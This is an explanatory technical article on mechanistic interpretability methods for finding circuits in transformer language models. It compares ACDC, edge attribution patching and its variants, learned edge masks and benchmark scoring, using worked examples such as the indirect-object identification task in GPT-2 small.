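The order in which the algorithm tests a node's incoming edges can also matter. Conmy and colleagues normally tested higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones within a layer, but on an induction task they got better results with the opposite order.

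### The cost of testing every edge

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, each with 20 heads and an MLP. That makes 756 components, about five times the 156 in GPT-2 small. Under the same counting method, GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and GPT-2 Large has about 811,000, or 25 times as many.

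On GPT-2 small, Conmy and colleagues' nine-head IOI run took 8 minutes on an A100, a data-centre GPU. They saved time by not splitting heads into query, key and value inputs, and some of their larger experiments took hours. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that ACDC took about 5 hours to find a circuit for a single IOI prompt in GPT-2 Large, also on an A100. Gradient estimates, which score all edges at once, took less than 10 seconds. ACDC is still usable on models of moderate size. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it 75 times in 2026 on Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

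### When either of two edges is enough

Testing edges one at a time can also miss important edges when either of two edges is enough to produce the output. Suppose a node receives two inputs, a and b, and outputs max(a, b). Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting a alone gives max(0, 1) = 1, so the output doesn't change and the edge scores zero. The same holds for b. A researcher who scores each edge separately and discards those with low scores will drop both, and the output will fall to 0.

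ACDC avoids that outcome because it tests each edge against the current subgraph. If it tests a first, it removes a because the output doesn't change. Corrupting b now gives max(0, 0) = 0, so it keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. Either circuit reproduces the output, but neither shows that the model has two ways of producing it. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer whose MLP computes OR on the outputs of two heads. ACDC kept one head, and a gradient-based method kept neither.

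Denoising finds both inputs, because restoring either one in the corrupted run gives max(1, 0) = 1. It finds neither if the node computes min(a, b), because both inputs then have to be present. The table shows how much the output changes when a researcher patches one input.

| Node computes | Corrupt one input of a clean run | Restore one input of a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| max(a, b), "either is enough" | 0 | 1 |
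| min(a, b), "both are needed" | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 1 | 1 |

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this pattern to classify edges. They search for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Edges that appear only in the noising circuit belong to an AND, edges that appear only in the denoising circuit belong to an OR, and edges in both contribute additively. This works only if the two searches are equally strict, because an additive edge that is narrowly excluded from one circuit would be misclassified as part of an AND or an OR.

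The more direct remedy is to corrupt edges in pairs, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs. *Circuit Condensation* estimated how long it would take to test every pair within circuits it had already extracted, which are far smaller than the full graph. Testing would have taken less than a day for only 15 of the 32 circuits.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Real models contain redundancy of this kind. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads compensate when the name movers are ablated. Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the ablated model and identified eight of these "backup name movers". Only four closely resembled the original name movers. Two others attended equally to both names before the ablation.

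Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, but the comparison fits ablating whole heads better than ablating edges. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 3 only when the name mover's output is missing. Ablating the name mover then leaves the logit difference unchanged. Corrupting only its edge to the output lowers the logit difference by 3, because the backup head still receives the name mover's clean output and stays inactive. The edge test therefore finds the name mover but not the backup, which contributes nothing on a clean run. Compensation can still hide edges further upstream. For example, corrupting a name mover's query changes the output it sends to every later head, and the backups can compensate.

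Some of the compensation comes from heads that suppress the predicted name less after the ablation. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated. These heads lower the logit of a name that earlier components have already predicted, so they subtract less when the name movers are gone. If a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and a negative head responds by subtracting 1, ablating the name mover lowers the difference by 2 instead of 3, even though no other head has taken over its role.

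Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that other layers compensated for an ablated attention layer even in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair on ordinary training text, not just artificial tasks. It measured every head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, looking at the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, and many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating one of these heads still left a small but noticeable change in the logits, which a search with a high threshold could miss.

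## How can all edges be scored at once?

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses two runs of the model and one calculation of gradients to estimate the effect of corrupting each edge in the graph. Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which extended Neel Nanda's method for single activations to edges. The estimates are quick to compute but rough, and most later methods correct particular errors in them.

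### From a patch to a gradient

A gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes as each entry of a vector changes. Corrupting the edge from component u to component v changes v's input from x to x − z + z′, where z and z′ are u's clean and corrupted outputs. A first-order Taylor expansion treats the metric M as a straight-line function of v's input:

M(x − z + z′) ≈ M(x) + (z′ − z) · ∇_v M

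Here ∇_v M is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. Subtracting M(x) from both sides leaves the estimated change in the metric, which is the EAP score:

EAP(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇_v M

A negative score means corrupting the edge lowers the metric. The exact score s(u → v) has the opposite sign because it measures how much the metric drops. For example, if u outputs (3, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, the difference is (−2, 1). If the gradient at v is (1, 0.5), the score is −2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5. Researchers usually rank edges by absolute score so that edges that lower the metric also count as important.

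One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge because v's input is a sum. Adding a small amount to any term of a sum has the same effect as adding it to the total, so all the edges into v share one gradient. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the model, computes the gradient at every node's input in a single pass from the output back to the embedding. GPT-2 small has 157 senders (the embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs) and 445 receiving inputs (three for each head, one for each MLP, and the output). With 157 differences and 445 gradients at each token position, a researcher can score all 32,491 edges by taking dot products and summing over positions.

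### Recovering known circuits

Syed and colleagues compared how well EAP and ACDC, which tests edges one by one, recovered the circuits that people had found by hand for IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. The signs of EAP's scores also made sense on IOI. Edges from the name movers mostly had negative scores, and edges from the negative name movers mostly had positive ones. Edges from heads earlier in the circuit, such as the induction heads, had scores centred on zero.

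The Docstring model is small enough to patch every edge exactly, so Syed and colleagues could check EAP's estimates against the patching results. The two agreed only weakly, with an R² of 0.27. They took the slope of the fitted line, 0.531, as a sign that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. The worst outliers were edges from the embeddings. When they moved such an edge gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change.

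Poor estimates can still give a good circuit if the edges that matter rank near the top. Syed and colleagues also suggest filtering the edges with EAP first, then running ACDC on those that remain. On Docstring, this combination did better than EAP alone.

### When the gradient is flat

EAP misses an edge altogether when the metric is flat around the clean value, which is more harmful than overshooting. Suppose the metric is min(z, 1), with z = 3 on the clean prompt and z = 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting z lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at z = 3 is 0, so EAP estimates a change of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0.

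Hanna and colleagues addressed this with integrated gradients, an older technique for measuring how much each input contributes to a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m points between the corrupted and the clean input. With m = 5, the points in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other points, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The estimate is −0.9 with m = 10 and −0.99 with m = 100.

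In a transformer, EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at every node:

EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v M(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here e and e′ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With m = 1 the formula reduces to EAP. The toy example is an easier case than a real model because the value under test moves in a straight line. In a transformer only the embeddings do, and an activation deeper in the model can follow any path between its two values. Adding steps therefore doesn't guarantee that an individual edge's score approaches its true effect.

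Blended inputs also make KL divergence usable as the metric, because its gradient is not zero at those inputs. The divergence between the clean run and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero and EAP would score every edge zero.

### Faithfulness on six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared both gradient methods with exact patching of each edge in GPT-2 small, using five steps for EAP-IG. They judged each method by the faithfulness of its circuits, which ranged from 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 if no smaller circuit was faithful.

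| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "…John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | Exact patching soon exceeds 0.8; EAP and EAP-IG level off at about 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | Exact patching leads up to 500 edges; both gradient methods still exceed 0.8 |
| Greater-Than | "…from the year 1741 to the year 17" → above 41 | EAP-IG leads EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
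| Capital to country | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG leads EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP's circuits are completely unfaithful below 1,000 edges |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | EAP-IG has a large lead over EAP, which grows with size |

On the subject-verb agreement task, EAP scored one essential edge too low, the one from the embedding to the first MLP. It also selected many heads with no incoming edges. Because these heads receive only corrupted input, Hanna and colleagues removed them, and nothing remained of EAP's 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

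On IOI, EAP-IG did worse than exact patching when the metric was the logit difference, but not when it was KL divergence. Exact patching isn't an upper limit on faithfulness, because it tests each edge on its own, and the best individual edges may not make the best circuit. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges, while neither exact-patching circuit did. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because a circuit can score well by leaving out heads that hurt performance.

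The reason EAP-IG works better is not obvious. Its scores correlate with the exact scores at above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's correlations are always lower. But its total error is hardly smaller than EAP's, and EAP's ranking of all edges is closer to the exact ranking. EAP-IG is better mainly among the top 50 or so edges, where mistakes matter most.

EAP-IG also needs few steps, and three gave nearly the same faithfulness as 50. Averaging the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, with no blended inputs, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. In the min(z, 1) example, this average gives −3 × 0.5 = −1.5, which overstates the edge's effect but doesn't miss it. Hanna and colleagues also compared EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and EAP-IG again did better wherever the two differed noticeably.

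### Overlap with a known circuit is not faithfulness

These results weaken the earlier case for EAP, which was based on its overlap with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit and found that its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. A circuit can contain nearly all the right nodes and still be unfaithful because it lacks one crucial edge.

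They found the same problem when they ran one task's circuit on another. The circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country share 58% of their combined nodes. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict this difference. The hypernymy circuit probably did better because it is much larger and contains more of what other tasks need.

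Node overlap is of some use, since it had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness across all pairs of tasks. But much of that correlation comes from the easy cases, where two circuits share almost everything or almost nothing.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Flat gradients are especially common in attention, because softmax levels off when one position receives nearly all the weight. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and one has an attention score 6 higher than the other, which gives it a weight of 0.998. If the corrupted key reduces this difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of about −0.5. The gradient at the clean value predicts a change of only −0.015.

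Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, deal with this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They studied nodes instead of edges, in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and used gradient scores to decide which nodes to patch exactly. Scoring a node too high therefore does little harm, because the exact patch reveals the error, but a node scored too low may never be patched.

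Gradient-based estimates can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose corrupting a head changes the metric by −3 directly and by +2.5 through later layers, for a total of −0.5. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as +3, the estimated total is zero. GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, making a new estimate each time, and averaging the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of −3, so the average is no longer zero.

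GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer. The evidence for the proposed explanation of why it helps is mixed. Of the three neurons it helped most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits the explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

AtP* combines both corrections, and Kramár and colleagues recommend it for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation usually depends on the particular prompts, so GradDrop helps less when scores are averaged over many pairs. In that case they recommend the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain gradients for neurons. They also provide a way to check for missed nodes, by patching random subsets of the low-scoring nodes to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

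### Replacing the gradient

Instead of averaging gradients, relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in the EAP-style product with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, *RelP*, 2025). That technique divides a model's output among its components by working backwards through the layers. RelP still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

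The coefficients come from treating parts of the calculation as constants. In layer normalisation, the constant is the number that divides the stream. For an activation function, it is the factor that multiplies the input to give the output. With min(z, 1) at z = 3, the output is 3 × 1/3, so the slope is 1/3 instead of 0. The estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is exactly right because the corrupted value of z is 0. If z fell only to 2, the metric wouldn't change, but the estimate would be −1/3.

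Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 IOI prompts in eight models, again scoring nodes instead of edges. The table gives the correlation with exact patching for four of the models, with the gradient's result before the arrow and RelP's after it.

| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
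| GPT-2 large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |

The improvement is largest for MLPs, where plain gradients are nearly useless in GPT-2 large. It is usually smaller for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 small plain gradients did slightly better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in these tests. The correlations are also much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, so it is unclear how well the method would work in even larger models.

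### Attention that repairs itself

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found another way that attention hides important components. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0. Its output is 1. Removing either of the first two positions shifts that position's weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. The output falls only if both are removed. This is the "either is enough" pattern within a single head, and both exact patching and the gradient fail here.

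The gradient of the output with respect to the attention score of position j is

s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

where s_k is the attention weight of position k and g_k is the effect of that weight on the output. Positions with the same g cancel, and positions with different g have almost no weight, so the whole sum is close to zero. Edin and colleagues' method recalculates the weights during the backward pass with a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even. The third position then has some weight, and the gradient no longer vanishes.

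The method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), also holds the scale in layer normalisation fixed and corrects for double counting in products. If an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to make a query and by 5 to make a key, their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the gradient predicts a loss of 360 because it counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key. GIM halves the gradient to get 180. If a component affected only the query, the gradient would be correct, and halving it would give 90 instead of 180. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for such cases.

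Averaged across the tasks and models of the MIB benchmark, GIM scored higher than EAP-IG on one measure of faithfulness and about the same on the other. EAP estimates the effect of corrupting one edge, while GIM approximates the effect of changing several interacting attention scores together. Edin and colleagues assume that these scores always change together, which may be wrong for some inputs.

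### Keeping positions apart

All these methods lose information if they sum an edge's scores over token positions, because +5 at one position and −5 at another cancel to 0. Haklay and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's edges on IOI with and without this cancellation, and the two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. Lists made in the same way from different samples of prompts differed by only 3.9%.

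Summing over positions can also overrate an edge. An edge that scores 10 at each of 15 positions totals 150, so it ranks above an edge that scores 100 at a single position, even though the second edge may be the crucial step. This effect changed the top 1% of edges about as much as cancellation did.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at every position. For edges that carry information between positions, it replaces one query, key or value, recalculates the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. This makes the softmax calculation exact, as in AtP*. On the Greater-Than task, PEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP's with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from the finer graph.

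### Scoring without a corrupted prompt

Every method so far needs a corrupted prompt. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid it by asking how much each incoming vector contributes to the sum at a node. If the sum is y and one of its terms is z, they calculate

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing by the total proximity of all the terms gives each term's importance. For example, if (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1), their proximities are 3 and 1, and their importances are 75% and 25%. The algorithm starts at the final position, keeps the edges above a threshold, and repeats the process for the nodes those edges come from.

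This method takes one forward pass and no gradients. Ferrando and Voita used it to trace IOI in 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC. It doesn't need prompt pairs, so they could also study ordinary text, which has none. In Llama 2-7B, they found heads that are important for text in general, such as those that attend to the previous token.

On IOI, the routes included most of the known heads and several generic ones. The generic heads disappeared when the researchers compared the results with those for prompts containing three different names. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both this method and path patching to study multilingual models, also reports that information flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

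Ferrando and Voita argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the corrupted prompt. In the Greater-Than task, the usual corrupted prompts have a start year ending in "01". The heads that matter for the original prompts were also active on these, because a correct answer still requires ruling out "00". When the ending was changed to "00", those heads became less important. This is a good reason to choose the corrupted prompt carefully, but a method that doesn't use one cannot separate the behaviour from everything else the model is doing.

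Proximity also measures a term's share of a sum rather than its effect on the answer. For example, (4, 0) and (−1, 1) add up to (3, 1). The second vector has a proximity of 0 and so gets no importance, although removing it would change both entries of the sum. Proximity can therefore miss a component that works by suppressing something.

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents Unpack, a method that keeps the sign of each contribution. It starts with each component's contribution to the answer's logit and passes this credit backwards to the tokens. At an attention head, it divides the credit among the earlier components that shaped the head's inputs (the query, key and value). It produces a list of complete paths, each with a positive or negative amount of credit and a label for the input it passed through. Unpack needs one forward pass and no gradients.

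On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Unpack gave the most credit to the indirect object 97% of the time, compared with 21% for a version that followed only the keys. Unpack also recovered the expected links between groups of heads, including the link from the heads that suppress the repeated name to the queries of the name movers. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, it gave the indirect object the most credit on every prompt.

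Chen and colleagues have tested Unpack only on IOI, where they knew which paths to look for. Unpack also describes the computation that took place, not what would happen if part of it were removed. In GPT-2 small, for instance, a name mover can receive a large share of the credit even though backup heads compensate when it is removed.

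## How is a circuit selected from the scores, and which methods do best?

One way to select a circuit is to keep every edge whose absolute score exceeds a fixed threshold. The right threshold differs between tasks and metrics, and the researcher learns the circuit's size only after applying it. Comparisons between methods therefore usually fix the size and keep the top n edges.

Both rules consider each edge separately, so the edges they keep may not connect the input to the output. Suppose a graph has a chain e → A → B → output, whose edges score 6, 5 and 1, and a direct edge e → output that scores 2. Keeping the top two edges gives a circuit of e → A and A → B. Neither edge leads into the output, so the circuit's output is the same as in a corrupted run.

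Greedy search instead builds the circuit backwards from the output. In the version that Mueller and colleagues describe, the circuit starts with only the output node. Each step adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, along with the node that edge comes from. In the example, the search adds e → output, then B → output, A → B and e → A. Every edge it adds leads to the output, but the two highest-scoring edges, A → B and e → A, come last because the weak edge that connects them to the output, B → output, has to be added first.

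With either rule, researchers then delete any node that has no incoming edges or no outgoing edges, and repeat this until no such nodes remain. If the greedy search stops after two edges, for example, B has no clean input, so only e → output survives. This clean-up emptied EAP's smaller circuits for subject-verb agreement. Mueller and colleagues found that greedy search was needed for good results only with information flow routes. That method's scores add up to 1 at each node, so they can't be compared across nodes.

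### Signed or absolute scores

Mueller and colleagues reverse the sign of the original EAP formula, so a positive score marks an edge that supports the right answer. The usual ranking by absolute score includes edges that work against the right answer, such as those from the negative name movers, while ranking by signed score leaves them out.

Suppose four edges contribute +4, +1, +1 and −2 to a logit difference of 4, their effects simply add, and the corrupted logit difference is 0. The two rankings then give these values of faithfulness:

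| Edges kept | Signed ranking | Absolute ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The signed ranking finds the parts that help with the task, but it produces circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does. The absolute ranking is better for describing the whole computation, though it can add an opposing edge before the edges that balance it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combine the two by reserving a set share of the circuit for the highest positive scores and filling the rest by absolute score. The best share varies between models and tasks, so it has to be tuned each time.

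### Choosing edges together with a learned mask

All these rules use scores that each describe a single edge, so they can drop both inputs of a node that computes max(a, b). A learned mask avoids this by testing many edges together and adjusting them all at once. Dropping both inputs would damage the output, so training favours keeping at least one.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give each edge a mask value z between 0 and 1. An edge with z = 1 carries its clean value, and one with z = 0 carries its corrupted value. Anything in between is a blend, so the input to a node is

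Σ_j [z_j y_j + (1 − z_j) y′_j]

where y_j and y′_j are the clean and corrupted outputs of component j. The model's own weights stay frozen. Gradient descent changes only the masks, to minimise

KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)²

The first term keeps the circuit's predictions close to the full model's. In the other two, s is the share of edges removed so far and t is the target for s, which rises during training. The method also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ throughout training so that the loss keeps favouring a small circuit. At the end, it rounds each mask to 0 or 1 at a threshold such as 0.5.

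Rounding the masks to 0 or 1 could break a circuit that works only with partly open edges. To prevent this, the method draws the masks at random during training from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1. It stretches a number between 0 and 1 to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and then 1. Bhaskar and colleagues also found that it was hard to reach small circuits by training edge masks alone, so they added a mask for each node that can switch off all its outgoing edges together.

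"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compares the method with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small, using separate prompts for training and testing. On an IOI dataset with 30 sentence templates, an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the graph's edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. Edge Pruning's advantage was small on a single-template version of IOI and on a gendered pronoun task. The next table gives the KL divergence (lower is better) and the running time on one H100 GPU for IOI circuits with about 3.4% of the edges.

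| Method | 200 prompts | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 5.2 hours | 0.88, 11.3 hours | not run |
| EAP | 3.47, 21 seconds | 3.66, 43 seconds | 3.78, 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 46 minutes | 0.22, 49 minutes | 0.20, 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning's running time barely grows because the number of training steps is fixed. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time.

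The method also recovered the circuits of both tracr models exactly, and it scaled to CodeLlama-13B, whose graph has about 3.9 million edges. The task for CodeLlama-13B was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". With an instruction prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges was 79.25% accurate, compared with 82% for the full model. With a few worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges was 87.25% accurate, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Although the circuits were nearly as accurate as the full model, they gave the same answer as it on only about 90% of prompts. The experiment used 32 H100 GPUs. The method needs extra memory because each node receives its own blend of clean and corrupted values, so the program has to store every component's output separately instead of keeping one running sum.

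Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), introduced in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, trains a probability θ that each edge belongs in the circuit. For each prompt, it sets the edge's mask as follows:

- between 0 and 1, chosen uniformly, with probability w = θ(1 − θ)
- exactly 1, with probability θ − w/2
- exactly 0, with probability 1 − θ − w/2

At θ = 0.5, the edge is partly open a quarter of the time. At θ = 0.9, it is partly open 9% of the time and fully open 85.5% of the time. An edge receives gradients only from draws in which it is partly open, so the method concentrates on edges whose inclusion is still uncertain, while most other edges are fully in or out. On IOI, the method found a circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many edges.

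### Subgraphs that must work alone

Edge Pruning and UGS can both fill removed edges with values from a corrupted prompt. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, consider that test too lenient because removed edges may still pass on useful information. On IOI, an edge's clean and corrupted values had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Their method, DiscoGP, sets everything outside the subgraph to zero. Chen and colleagues, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call a subgraph a "sheaf" if it contributes to the behaviour and can also perform the task with everything else set to zero.

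DiscoGP trains masks on the model's weights as well as on its edges. In the forward pass each mask is exactly 0 or 1, but the backward pass uses the gradient of the underlying continuous value. The loss has three parts:

- *Faithfulness:* the subgraph should give the full model's answer.
- *Completeness:* the rest of the model, without the subgraph, should do no better than guessing.
- *Sparsity:* the subgraph should keep few weights and edges.

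After training, a graph search deletes anything that no longer connects to both the input and the output.

An ACDC circuit with 2.45% of GPT-2 small's edges got 51.6% of IOI prompts right when everything else was set to zero, about the same as guessing between the two names. DiscoGP's subgraph got 100% right with 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights. On factual questions such as naming a country's capital, ACDC scored 0.1% and DiscoGP scored 98.5%.

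The comparison favours DiscoGP because it was trained under the test conditions. ACDC's circuit was meant to run alongside corrupted values, which supply the background that both prompts share. Replacing those values with zeros removes that background, and most of the resulting damage comes from spoofing. A sheaf has to include whatever keeps the model running, which may be why Yu and colleagues found that theirs kept every MLP. A circuit that isolates how the model handles a repeated name has a different purpose. Chen and colleagues also report that one task can have several sheaves.

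The completeness test barely distinguishes DiscoGP from ACDC on IOI. The model's accuracy fell to 49.2% without DiscoGP's subgraph and to 50.6% without ACDC's. Mueller and colleagues point out that it is easy to damage performance without removing the whole circuit.

### Training an agent to remove edges

Learned masks start again for every behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to learn a procedure that carries over from one behaviour to another. The method uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent begins with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After each cut, one run of the model measures

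f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge cut. The reward for a step is the change in

w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of edges left and τ is a target for f. The first term rewards a small circuit. The second applies only when f is below the target, and λ is large enough to make that costly.

Khadka trained one agent on four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, then applied it to seven other behaviours without further training. It reached f = 0.997 on gendered pronouns but only 0.826 on a simple syllogism. Eighty more rounds of training on the syllogism raised f to 0.92 and cut the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290.

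The table compares circuit sizes for a target f of at least 0.9, with the f reached in brackets. The agent had extra training on the last two behaviours.

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG, greedy search | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
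| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest faithful circuit on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. The trained agent improves on the ranking it starts from, since its circuits were at least as faithful as the same number of top-scoring edges on nine of the ten. Using the agent takes about 2,500 runs of the model per behaviour, compared with an average of about 8,300 for ACDC, but training it took about 600,000 runs. It would have to be used on roughly 100 new behaviours before it saved runs overall. The extra training takes another 40,000 runs per behaviour, more than ACDC's whole search.

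### Scoring a method at every circuit size

These comparisons use different tasks, circuit sizes and ways of removing edges, so their results can't be combined into one ranking. The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues standardises all three. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). The benchmark tests each model only on the tasks it can do.

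For each method, the benchmark measures the faithfulness f of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. It summarises the resulting curve in two scores, where k is the share of edges kept:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. Including edges that help with the task raises CPR, so the benchmark selects edges by signed score for this metric. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Its best value is 0, when the circuit matches the model at every circuit size. For CMD, the benchmark selects edges by absolute score.

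For a small example, suppose faithfulness is 0, 0.8, 1.1 and 1 at sizes 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each interval by the average of the values at its ends:

CPR = 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.945

The distances from 1 are 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so

CMD = 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.145

The value of 1.1 raises CPR but counts against the circuit in CMD.

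Both scores give most of their weight to large circuits. Sizes from 50% to 100% of the edges make up half the range. Sizes below 1% make up only a hundredth of it, although the circuits people try to interpret are usually that small. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of only about 0.015. A CMD close to 0 therefore doesn't show that a method finds good small circuits, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods may come from those circuits alone.

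### Results on the benchmark

The table gives some of the CMD scores Mueller and colleagues report for the public test set. EAP-IG has two rows because one version blends the prompts' embeddings and the other blends activations separately at each layer, which takes more runs of the model.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
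| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG (embeddings) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
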